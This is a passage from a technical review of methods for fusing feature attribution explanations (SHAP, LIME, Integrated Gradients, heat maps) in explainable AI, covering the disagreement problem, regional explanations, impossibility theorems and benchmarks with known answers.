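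To lower sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues also explain a new case by combining the Shapley values of the most similar cases in the training data. They compare this to how doctors reason from earlier patients. The approach applies one method to several inputs instead of combining several methods. The explanation changes slowly from case to case, but it partly describes the predictions for other cases.

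### Fusers trained on human masks

The designs so far derive their target from the model or from the explanations themselves. Another approach is to train an algorithm on examples of good heat maps so that it learns how to combine the members. Zou, Goh and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for clinicians in *Ensemble Image Explainable AI (XAI) Algorithm for Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia and COVID-19*. It combines Grad-CAM++ maps with the positive part of SHAP maps using kernel ridge regression, which can learn curved relationships and penalises complicated ones. A regression needs a target to learn from, and for medical images the obvious source is a set of areas marked by experts.

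*CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Longo and Biecek, 2024) trains a convolutional network to combine heat maps from three, four or seven methods. Training rewards overlap between the network's output and a mask of the object that a person has annotated pixel by pixel. In the best design, each heat map has its own encoder, and the network joins the encoders' outputs. On test images, the average intersection over union with the masks was 0.60.

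Someone has to annotate masks for the classes of interest, and the best design is large. Its parameter count is 17.7 million times the square of the number of members, so with seven members it has about 866 million parameters, far more than any of the classifiers it helps to explain.

The fused maps ranked first among the explanations for localisation, which is close to what the network was trained to do. They ranked near the top for faithfulness and in the middle for robustness.

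The main objection is that a mask marks where the object is, not what the classifier used. Suppose a classifier recognises ladybirds by the leaves they sit on. Accurate heat maps would highlight the leaf, and a user could discover the fault. But the mask covers the insect, so training penalises the fuser for highlighting the leaf and rewards it for highlighting the insect, which would hide the fault from the user. Mahlau and Nolde reject localisation scores for a similar reason, because boxes drawn by people are a poor measure of how the model makes its decisions.

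One result from Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues supports this objection. They trained the same kind of network on the original photographs without any explanations, and it found the objects almost as well as the network given seven heat maps. They conclude that the heat maps preserve the relevant information in the photograph. But the result also means the task can be solved without any information about the classifier.

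They also blanked out each member in turn to measure how much the fuser depended on it. The fuser depended most on guided backpropagation, which partly reconstructs the photograph. Without it, the intersection over union fell by 0.096. Without Guided Grad-CAM, which contains guided backpropagation, the score fell by 0.048. Removing any of the other five changed the score by less than 0.014, and removing LIME or Integrated Gradients made almost no difference.

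The risk depends on how flexible the fuser is. A weighted average of heat maps cannot highlight an object that none of them marks, even if its weights come from human masks. A large network that takes whole maps as input can recognise an object from faint outlines and fill it in. One can test for this by giving the trained fuser heat maps from a classifier with random weights. If the fuser still outlines the object, it has learned to find objects rather than to explain the classifier.

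Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues ran a related test in which they scrambled the classifier's weights and measured how much the fused map changed. The fuser with three members did fairly well, but the one with four scored low, and they suggest that the choice of members may be the cause. They also use the fuser to compare classifiers, by how well it can recover the objects from each classifier's heat maps. The mask is a reasonable target for that purpose if the comparison subtracts what the fuser could have learned from the photograph alone.

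## The view that disagreement should be shown or reduced at its source

Fusing explanation methods can hide how a model works, even when each method is calculated correctly. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from ten time and weather features. They ranked the features by their importance over the whole dataset. The feature recording whether it was a working day ranked second under permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other records and measures how much the output changes. The same feature ranked fourth under SHAP and had no importance under partial dependence, which varies one feature and averages the output over the values of all the others.

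If the working day feature is counted as last of ten under partial dependence, its average rank across the three methods is 5.3, which makes it look moderately important. The three separate results are more informative. The working day matters only in combination with other features, mainly the hour, because the model predicts rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days. Partial dependence averages this interaction away, SHAP includes part of it, and permutation importance includes all of it. Laberge and colleagues object that averaging ranks leaves the cause of such a disagreement unexamined.

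### Showing the disagreement

The simplest alternative to fusion is to show users all the explanations together. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built an interface that places TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME side by side for the same random forest. Each method has a panel with one row per feature, divided into cells for ranges of that feature's values. A cell's colour shows the average score of the test records in that range, red if the score counts towards the selected class and blue if it counts against.

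The interface also shows the forest's decision rules. Each path through a decision tree is an if-then rule, and a square on each cell shows how many rules for the selected class use that range of values. A user looks for cells where the colours differ between panels or conflict with the squares.

On the German Credit data, the forest predicted whether an applicant was a bad risk with 76 per cent accuracy. All three methods treated savings below 100 marks as a sign of bad risk, and many rules supported this. The three methods also agreed on the effect of other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. All three treated the youngest applicants as riskier. TreeSHAP and LIME also gave negative scores to several older groups, while Kernel SHAP gave them scores close to zero.

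The second case study used 2,148 weather events. The forest predicted whether ice in clouds appeared in the output of the weather model ICON, in observations or in both. The three attribution methods showed the same general pattern, differing mainly in the strength of the colours. The rules were harder to reconcile with the attributions, because an event's minimum height appeared in many rules for all three classes although its cells were mostly pale. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues explain that a split deep in a tree adds to the rule count even if few records reach it, whereas an attribution depends on how far the prediction moves. The contradiction over instalment plans could have the same cause.

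Because the cells show averages, the view can also miss disagreement. Suppose TreeSHAP gives two applicants in the same age range scores of 0.2 and −0.2, and LIME gives them −0.2 and 0.2. Both averages are zero, so both cells are neutral and the methods appear to agree, although they contradict each other about both applicants.

Showing everything also demands a lot of the user. With 32 features, three methods and three classes, the full weather comparison would have 288 rows of coloured cells. Users judge agreement by eye because the system does not calculate it. Only one of the three experts who tried the system agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction.

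### Investigating before drawing conclusions

A visible difference still needs an explanation. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a much larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no difference that could account for it.

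The scores for age show why the order of the steps matters. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP pass the first step because both panels show the same class and features. The second step is to check which version of TreeSHAP the analyst used. If both methods use the marginal version with the same baseline data, they converge on the same Shapley values. Any remaining gap is then sampling error in Kernel SHAP and is not evidence of how the model treats age.

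A comparison of SHAP with LIME always stops at the second step, because the two methods weight altered inputs differently. The protocol therefore prevents false alarms, but applying it strictly would also mean discarding the result for working days, where the gap reveals an interaction. A mismatch at the second step is a good reason to ask what property of the model would produce such a gap.

### Dividing the data into regions

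If interactions cause the disagreement, one remedy is to explain the model separately on parts of the data where the interactions are weak. Laberge and colleagues give the example of a model that returns $x_0$ if $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2$ otherwise, where each feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At $x_0 = 0.8$, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, the output is 0.8. The first three rows of the table use the whole dataset as the baseline, and the last row uses only cases with $x_1 \ge 0$.

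| Calculation | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence (pure effect) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| SHAP (partial effect) | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Replacing one feature (full effect) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All three, within the region | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Within the region the model is simply $x_0$, so there is no interaction left to divide between features. Laberge and colleagues show that the three methods agree whenever the model is additive, that is, a sum of functions of single features. But the regional scores measure something different, because they compare the input only with others in its region. The score of $x_1$ falls to zero even though $x_1$ determined which formula applied. That information is now in the description of the region, so an explanation that omits the description is incomplete.

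#### The objective and the splitting procedure

Laberge and colleagues find regions with a decision tree that they call an FD-Tree. One version minimises the squared error that remains when the model is replaced by its additive part. Another directly minimises the gap between pure and full effects. GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, extends the second approach to other pairs of explanations and to disagreement caused by correlated features. It looks for regions $\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_K$ that minimise

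$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega_k}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi^{(1)}_i(x) - \phi^{(2)}_i(x)\big)\Big] + \alpha K.$$

Here $\phi^{(1)}$ and $\phi^{(2)}$ are two attributions that use only data from the region to fill in absent features, and $\ell$ is the squared or absolute difference. The term $\alpha K$ penalises each extra region. GRANITE compares full with pure effects to reduce interactions, and conditional with marginal effects to reduce the influence of correlated features.

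The number of possible partitions is infinite, so GRANITE builds a tree one split at a time:

1. For each feature and each pair of records in a sample, it runs the model on the second record with that feature's value taken from the first. It stores all the outputs.
2. For each feature, it tries up to 39 thresholds by default. It calculates the disagreement on both sides from the stored outputs and chooses the split with the lowest total.
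3. It repeats this on each side until the tree reaches its maximum depth, a region has fewer than 40 records or the disagreement falls below $\alpha$.
4. It works back up the tree and undoes any split that reduces the disagreement by less than the penalty for the extra regions.

In the earlier example $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, a split on $X_2$ turns the interaction into $3X_1$ in one region and $-3X_1$ in the other, so the pure and full effects of $X_1$ agree. A split on $X_3$ makes $X_3$ constant within each region, so $X_4$ carries no further information about it and conditional filling no longer gives $X_4$ extra credit.

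#### Results

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on the bike rental data. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained on test records for a gradient-boosted tree model. Trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 have at most two, four and eight regions.

| Effects compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure, individual predictions | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Full and pure, overall importance | 42 | 16 | 6 |
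| Conditional and marginal, individual predictions | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and marginal, overall importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. But some of the reduction may be automatic, because predictions vary less around their average in a small region, which shrinks both the scores and the differences between them. The percentages do not correct for this.

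Laberge and colleagues had examined the problem on 60 tree-based models and six datasets. Even random splits reduced disagreement, but FD-Trees reduced it significantly more. FD-Trees also reduced it more than ordinary regression trees, although the regression trees produced the smallest scores, so the gain doesn't come only from smaller scores.

The regions themselves can also be informative. On the Adult census data, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Being older counted against a high income for married people but towards one for unmarried people. An explanation averaged over several methods, with the whole dataset as the baseline, would not show this reversal.

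#### When regions work poorly

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly. For the smooth interaction $f = x_1x_2$, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1, no split removes the interaction entirely. Each halving of either feature's range cuts the average squared disagreement to a quarter, so getting it below 1 per cent takes four rounds of halving and produces 16 regions. A user then has to read 16 explanations instead of one. Two nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary can also get different explanations, even if the model's output barely changes between them.

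Grouping features is another way to reduce interactions. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that methods that score groups of features, such as patches of pixels, disagree because of interactions between the groups. For $f = x_1x_2 + x_3$ at $(2, 3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Shapley values are $(3, 3, 1)$ and occlusion gives $(6, 6, 1)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, both methods give 6 to the group and 1 to $x_3$. Grouping loses detail, because the explanation no longer scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately.

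### Training the model for agreement

Regions and groups leave the model as it is. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train a new one on which the methods agree better. Their loss function combines the usual classification loss with the correlation between two attributions $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big].$$

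Here $p$ is the Pearson correlation of the scores, and $s$ is the correlation of their ranks by absolute value. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters, and $\mu$, usually 0.75, balances the two correlations. The paper prints the correlations with a plus sign, but minimising that formula would increase disagreement, so the sign is reversed here to match the method's stated aim.

Because training requires attributions with usable derivatives, Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. They reasoned that if the gradient at the input matches the average gradient along the path from the baseline, the model should be close to linear along that path.

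#### Agreement on other methods

They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California Housing test data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods used in training rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. Admoni and colleagues had found no such transfer between attribution methods when they trained language models to write explanations that one method ranked highly. The penalty used here instead changes the shape of the function that all the methods explain.

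The trained networks became more linear, but that does not fully explain the improved agreement. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made other networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement. One possible reason is that even in a perfectly linear model, methods that return slopes and methods that return contributions can rank the features differently.

#### The cost in accuracy

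The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with $\mu = 0.75$ for the networks trained for agreement.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which is easy to explain. By that standard, the loss on Bank Marketing was negligible at $\lambda = 0.5$. On California Housing, the same setting removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. When they used only the Pearson correlation on that dataset, accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent, below the linear model's.

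The method also requires access to the model's training. A bank that buys a credit model from a supplier cannot use the method, and neither can an auditor who has to explain decisions that a model has already made.

#### Whether trained-in agreement shows that explanations are right

The training could make methods agree by making their explanations uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which a good model should ignore, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in the top five. If features were ranked at random, this would happen about 98 or 99 per cent of the time.

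On Bank Marketing and Electricity, the trained networks did at least as well as the ordinary ones under all six attribution methods. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, the rate fell from 43.1 to 0.1 per cent. On California Housing, the trained networks did worse under five of the six. Most of the changes were small, but for SHAP the rate rose from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent, even as agreement between methods improved. The test also covers only the random features, so it doesn't check whether the real ones are in the right order.

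Agreement between attribution methods is good evidence if there is a mathematical reason for it, as in an additive model. A high correlation between their explanations on a network that is still nonlinear gives no such guarantee. In either case, the explanations describe the new network and cannot settle a disagreement about the old one.

Two methods can also agree on a score that many users would call wrong. In the earlier table, SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0.15, although the output does not depend on $x_2$ when $x_1 \ge 0$. This happens because SHAP also averages over cases where $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ does matter. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to locally irrelevant features in piecewise linear models even when the features are independent, and shows that LIME has a similar problem.

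Their own method, R-LOCO, forms regions without trying to make existing methods agree. It trains one model with all the features and then, for each feature, another model without it, and records how much the error on each case rises when that feature is missing. It then groups cases with similar increases and gives each case its group's average increase for each feature. Since it compares the predictions of several models with the true outcomes, it measures how much a feature helps prediction, which can differ from how the original model used that feature.

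### The case for a single answer

Supporters of fusion can reply that these alternatives suit analysts better than people who have to act. A loan officer who must give an applicant the reasons for a refusal can't hand over three conflicting lists or retrain the model. In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie (2025) weights methods by their robustness, aiming for a single coherent explanation. A rule fixed in advance also prevents the officer from choosing the most convenient list, which the survey by Krishna and colleagues suggests is a real risk.

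But a single method, fixed in advance with a baseline that suits the question, also gives one answer and limits discretion. Its scores have a definite meaning, which fused scores often lack. Fusion has an advantage only if nobody can say which question the explanation should answer, or if the methods give noisy estimates of the same quantity.

Using regions makes this choice matter less. Where regions bring the methods close together, the average is nearly the same as each method's result, so fusing does little harm and adds little. Where the methods still differ, a list of average ranks could show the highest and lowest rank beside each feature. The working day would then have an average rank of 5.3 and a range from second to last. The user would still get one list, and an analyst could see where to look for an interaction.

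## Whether there is one correct explanation to recover

Averaging reduces error only if there is a correct attribution that the member methods miss. One way to test that assumption is to pick a fact users want to learn from an attribution and check whether the scores can be used to determine it. Users often want to know what the model would do if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. These questions have definite answers, even though nobody can find them by inspecting the weights of a large network.

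### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably reveal such facts. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

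Suppose a user has two hypotheses about a feature near the input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models for which the second is true. The theorem states that

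$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not.

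When a model is a sum of single-feature functions $f_j$, linearity makes the score of feature $j$ depend on $f_j$ alone, and completeness fixes that score at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, where $X_j$ comes from the baseline. Changing $f_j$ far from the input can change the expected value, and so the score, while leaving $f_j$ the same near the input. A model that rises with feature $j$ near the input and a model that falls with it can therefore give the feature the same score.

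For example, take one feature with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls with a slope of −1, so it is also 1 at $x = 1$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both models, but increasing the feature from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

The theorem rules out inferring a model's behaviour near an input from the scores of a complete and linear attribution method. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which would make disagreement unavoidable. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and all such methods agree on the models used in the proof. Their scores are also calculated correctly, since a score of 1 matches the change in output from the baseline.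 The theorem also differs from the no free lunch theorem, which only guarantees that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, possibly one far from the input.

#### Beyond the worst case

A worst-case result could depend on strange models that training never produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability and $n = 2$, the score at $x = 1$ is $0.36a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. With $a = 1$, the score is −0.64 even though increasing the feature raises the output. The score and slope have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which is true of about 31 per cent of the models.

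They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in both directions. They checked whether the attribution could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image tests used single pixels, so they do not show how well scores for whole regions would do.

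A user with a specific question can instead run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the model's output, if the output cannot change faster than the input. The check would have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent change in output caused by changing the pixels by up to 5 per cent, and it would raise no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

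*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, so a rich class of models is not the only obstacle. The paper also includes a positive result for attributions that score groups of features instead of single features.

### What a fused explanation inherits

If every member method is complete and linear for the same baseline, the theorem also applies to any fused explanation. A weighted average of such methods is itself complete and linear, but the result covers other kinds of fusion too, because Bilodeau and colleagues construct one model on which all these methods return the same chosen score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore give identical lists for a rising model and a falling one, and no average, vote or set of tuned weights can distinguish the two models when the lists being combined are the same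 for both. Showing the lists side by side does not help either, and their perfect agreement could give false confidence.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, or to LRP, whose scores can depend on the network's internal structure. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Averaging the gradient with other methods in an ensemble can destroy this information. The table adds a model C, which is model B with the sign of its output reversed.

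| Model | Output as the feature rises above 1 | Gradient | SHAP | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | falls | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | rises | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient alone distinguishes B from C, but the average does not. Any fixed weights have this problem, because SHAP's score can take any value regardless of the slope, so it can always offset the gradient's score. Weights tuned separately for each prediction could do better if the methods' scores differ, because the tuning gets extra information from running the model on altered inputs.

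### How simple the model has to be

The theorem leaves open what an attribution reveals about simpler models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study this question for tabular data. They assume that the user knows which class of functions the model belongs to and has already seen the prediction. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it rules out at least one pattern of outputs that the user's prior knowledge allowed. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single pattern in a tiny region around the input is enough.

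| Method | Uninformative if the model can be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on the slope | a function with limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Marginal SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, with a rule that has exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

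Marginal SHAP is also uninformative for sums of single-feature trees of any depth, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The contribution at an income of 30,000 gives no information about the contribution at 30,001 if the function can jump anywhere between them.

Correlated features can also remove the information. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative about them if the data cover the whole grid. If two features are always equal, all the data lie on the diagonal, but marginal SHAP also runs the model on cells off the diagonal. Changing the model there can produce any SHAP scores without changing a single prediction on real data. (This part of the proof assumes that the functions have an average output of zero.)

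Knowing how simple a model is can make an explanation of it useful. Suppose the gradient for one feature is 2 and the slope changes by at most 4 for each unit that the feature moves. If the feature increases by $t$, the output rises by between $2t - 2t^2$ and $2t + 2t^2$. At $t = 0.5$, the rise must be between 0.5 and 1.5. Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, the output could start to fall almost immediately.

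Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold if the user sees the method's explanations for any finite number of inputs, so more explanations do not make up for a missing limit. They do not prove this for fusion, which applies several methods to one input. But a fused score cannot contain more information about the model than the member scores it was calculated from.

These results concern what a user can conclude with certainty. A trained model may be much simpler than the most complex model in its class, so an attribution can still be a useful clue when debugging, as Günther and colleagues accept. The results are a more serious problem for a refused applicant who wants to rely on the explanation.

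### Averages that answer a question

Even if an attribution does not reveal how the model behaves near the input, it can correctly answer the question it was designed for. Some averages also do this, such as unscaled Shapley values averaged over several baselines. They keep their meaning because the Shapley formula multiplies differences in the value function $v$ by fixed weights. For any two value functions and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

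$$\phi(\lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda) v_2) = \lambda\,\phi(v_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\phi(v_2).$$

Integrated Gradients scores can be averaged over baselines in the same way.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be averaged if they share a single baseline. SHAP averages credit over routes from the baseline to the input that change one feature at a time, with one route for each order of the features, while Integrated Gradients follows the straight line. For $f = ab^2$ at $(1, 1)$, SHAP gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(1/3, 2/3)$, so the average is $(5/12, 7/12)$. This average is the expected credit if a coin toss decides between the straight line and a random one-at-a-time route, and it still sums to the output of 1.

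An average of two explanations can have a definite meaning without being useful. The average of marginal and conditional SHAP is the exact Shapley attribution for the average of their value functions, but, as with the insurance premiums, it doesn't suit either version's purpose.

An average of a gradient and a Shapley value has no such interpretation, because the two are in different units. Suppose a model predicts a house price, in thousands, as twice the floor area in square metres plus 30 for each bathroom. The house has 100 square metres and two bathrooms, and the baseline house has 80 square metres and one bathroom. The Shapley values are 40 for area and 30 for bathrooms, and the gradients are 2 and 30. The averages are 21 and 30, so bathrooms rank first. Measuring area in units of 100 square metres raises its gradient to 200 and its average to 120, so area ranks first, even though the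 prediction and the Shapley values are unchanged.

Normalising the scores removes the units but breaks the linearity. If each complete attribution is divided by its own sum, each baseline gets a weight proportional to $1/(f(x) - f(x'))$, so the baseline whose output is closest to the prediction counts most. For $f = 2a + ab$ at $(1, 3)$, the output differs by 5 from the baseline $(0, 0)$ and by 2 from $(1, 1)$, so the weights are 2/7 and 5/7 instead of equal. The weights also change from one input to the next. Dividing all the attributions by one common constant preserves the linearity, but it does not put methods with different units on the same scale.

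### How independent the members are

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that all the members do estimate the same quantity. The benefit of averaging then depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each of $J$ methods has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has the correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\,r\sigma^2\big) = \sigma^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\Big).$$

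The table shows this as a fraction of one method's variance.

| Correlation $r$ | 5 methods | 20 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five methods reduces the variance by 16 per cent, about as much as 1.2 independent methods would. Adding more methods can never bring the variance below 80 per cent of a single method's. An error $b$ that all the methods share adds $b^2$ to the mean squared error, however many methods there are.

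Many published ensembles consist mostly of related methods. All five methods in Rieger and Hansen's average use gradients, and so do eight of the ten in the study by Xu and colleagues, if modified backward passes count as gradients. LIME is also related to gradient methods. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that when LIME uses many altered images, its score for a superpixel is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores inside it.

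Nobody can measure $r$ without knowing the correct attribution, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose eight gradient methods and two occlusion methods have error correlations of 0.8 within each family and 0.2 between families. The plain average of all ten has 0.63 times the variance of one method. Averaging just one method from each family gives 0.60, so adding the other eight with equal weight increases the variance. Averaging within each family first, and then across the two families, gives 0.53. A designer who wants to reduce error should therefore give equal weight to families rather than to methods.

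Attribution methods can easily share an error. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, occlusion with black patches and LRP with the basic rule all give the black ball a score of zero, as gradient times input does, so their average is also zero. This is an error only if the user wanted to know what the ball contributed compared with, say, an empty white background.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a shared error that no choice of baseline removes. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps a model correct another feature. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. In their simplest case, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where the target $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which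 recovers $Y$ exactly. If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, the contributions with a zero baseline are −2 for $X_1$ and 3 for $X_2$, so the larger one goes to $X_2$, which carries no information about $Y$ on its own.

Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give suppressors non-zero scores, although for Shapley values this can depend on the value function. A fused explanation will normally do the same. An engineer checking the model's formula would correctly conclude from such a score that it uses $X_2$. A doctor looking for causes or signs of a disease would be misled, and would find the score more convincing because five methods agree.

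### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a fused explanation directly if they know the correct scores, but such tests are rare. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020) ran the most extensive one in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*. They generated 45 datasets, varying the number of features (20, 60 or 100), the level of noise (three levels) and the share of features that affect the outcome. On each dataset they trained a random forest, boosted trees, a support vector model and a neural network, and they ran each experiment ten times.

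They measured feature importance with permutation importance and SHAP for all four models and with Integrated Gradients for the network, which gave nine lists. They then compared fusions of all nine lists with averages of a single method's lists across the models. Their majority vote finds the rank that most lists give a feature and averages only the scores from those lists. The table shows the mean absolute error in hundredths, so lower is better.

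| Features that matter | Permutation importance | SHAP | Mean of all lists | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 80% | 13.8 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| 100% | 16.5 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The mean had a lower error in every row than either single method, though often by less than the standard deviation of the results. The vote did best when most features mattered, but worse than SHAP when few did. Rengasamy and colleagues justify averaging with the formula for independent errors, $\sigma^2/N$. If that formula held and all the lists were equally accurate, averaging all nine lists instead of SHAP's four would reduce the typical error by a third. Averaged over the noise levels, the mean's error was about 9 per cent lower than SHAP's. Correlated or shared errors would explain the gap, although Integrated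 Gradients' poor accuracy may also contribute.

This is limited evidence for fusing explanations of one prediction. The scores describe importance over a whole dataset, and the fusion combines models as well as methods. The correct answer also comes from the formula that generated the data, and a trained network may not use the same features. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises this objection against synthetic tests in general. Averaging over four models can cancel some of their departures from the formula. That helps someone studying the data, but an explanation of one model should show that model's departures.

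Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) also used simulated data in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* and found that SHAP and LIME could misrepresent the true relationships even when the model predicted well. Explanations were more accurate on datasets where equally accurate models had similar explanations. This supports checking whether models agree when the aim is to learn about the data, but it does not show that explanations of a single model are more likely to be accurate when different methods agree.

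Three papers offer better tests. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, so that the model's behaviour is known as well. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) compares sixteen individual methods on images with known answers. It also includes simple edge filters that ignore the model, and a fused heat map should have to beat these too. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) covers images, time series and tables, and defines the correct scores by intervening on the inputs.

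Even with a handcrafted model, it can be unclear which attribution scores are correct. The formula $f = 2a + ab$ is completely known, yet four standard calculations give four different attributions for it. A benchmark that defines importance by intervention uses only one of the possible definitions, so it will favour methods that use the same one.

The clearest exception is a feature that the model ignores. Its correct score is zero for almost every question, apart from those that conditional SHAP answers, so the members' scores for it are pure error. If those errors are independent and vary around zero, averaging the signed scores shrinks them towards zero. Some fusion methods, such as that of Decker and colleagues, take absolute values first, which stops the errors from cancelling. If the errors are also normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the absolute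 values approaches about $0.8\sigma$ as more methods are added.

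## Whether quality scores can be trusted to judge a fused explanation

Tests with known answers are rare, so nearly all the evidence for fusion comes from quality scores. Most of these scores compare an attribution with how the model behaves when features are removed or disturbed. Like the attribution methods, these scores require choosing a substitute for each removed feature.

### What the tests assume about a removed feature

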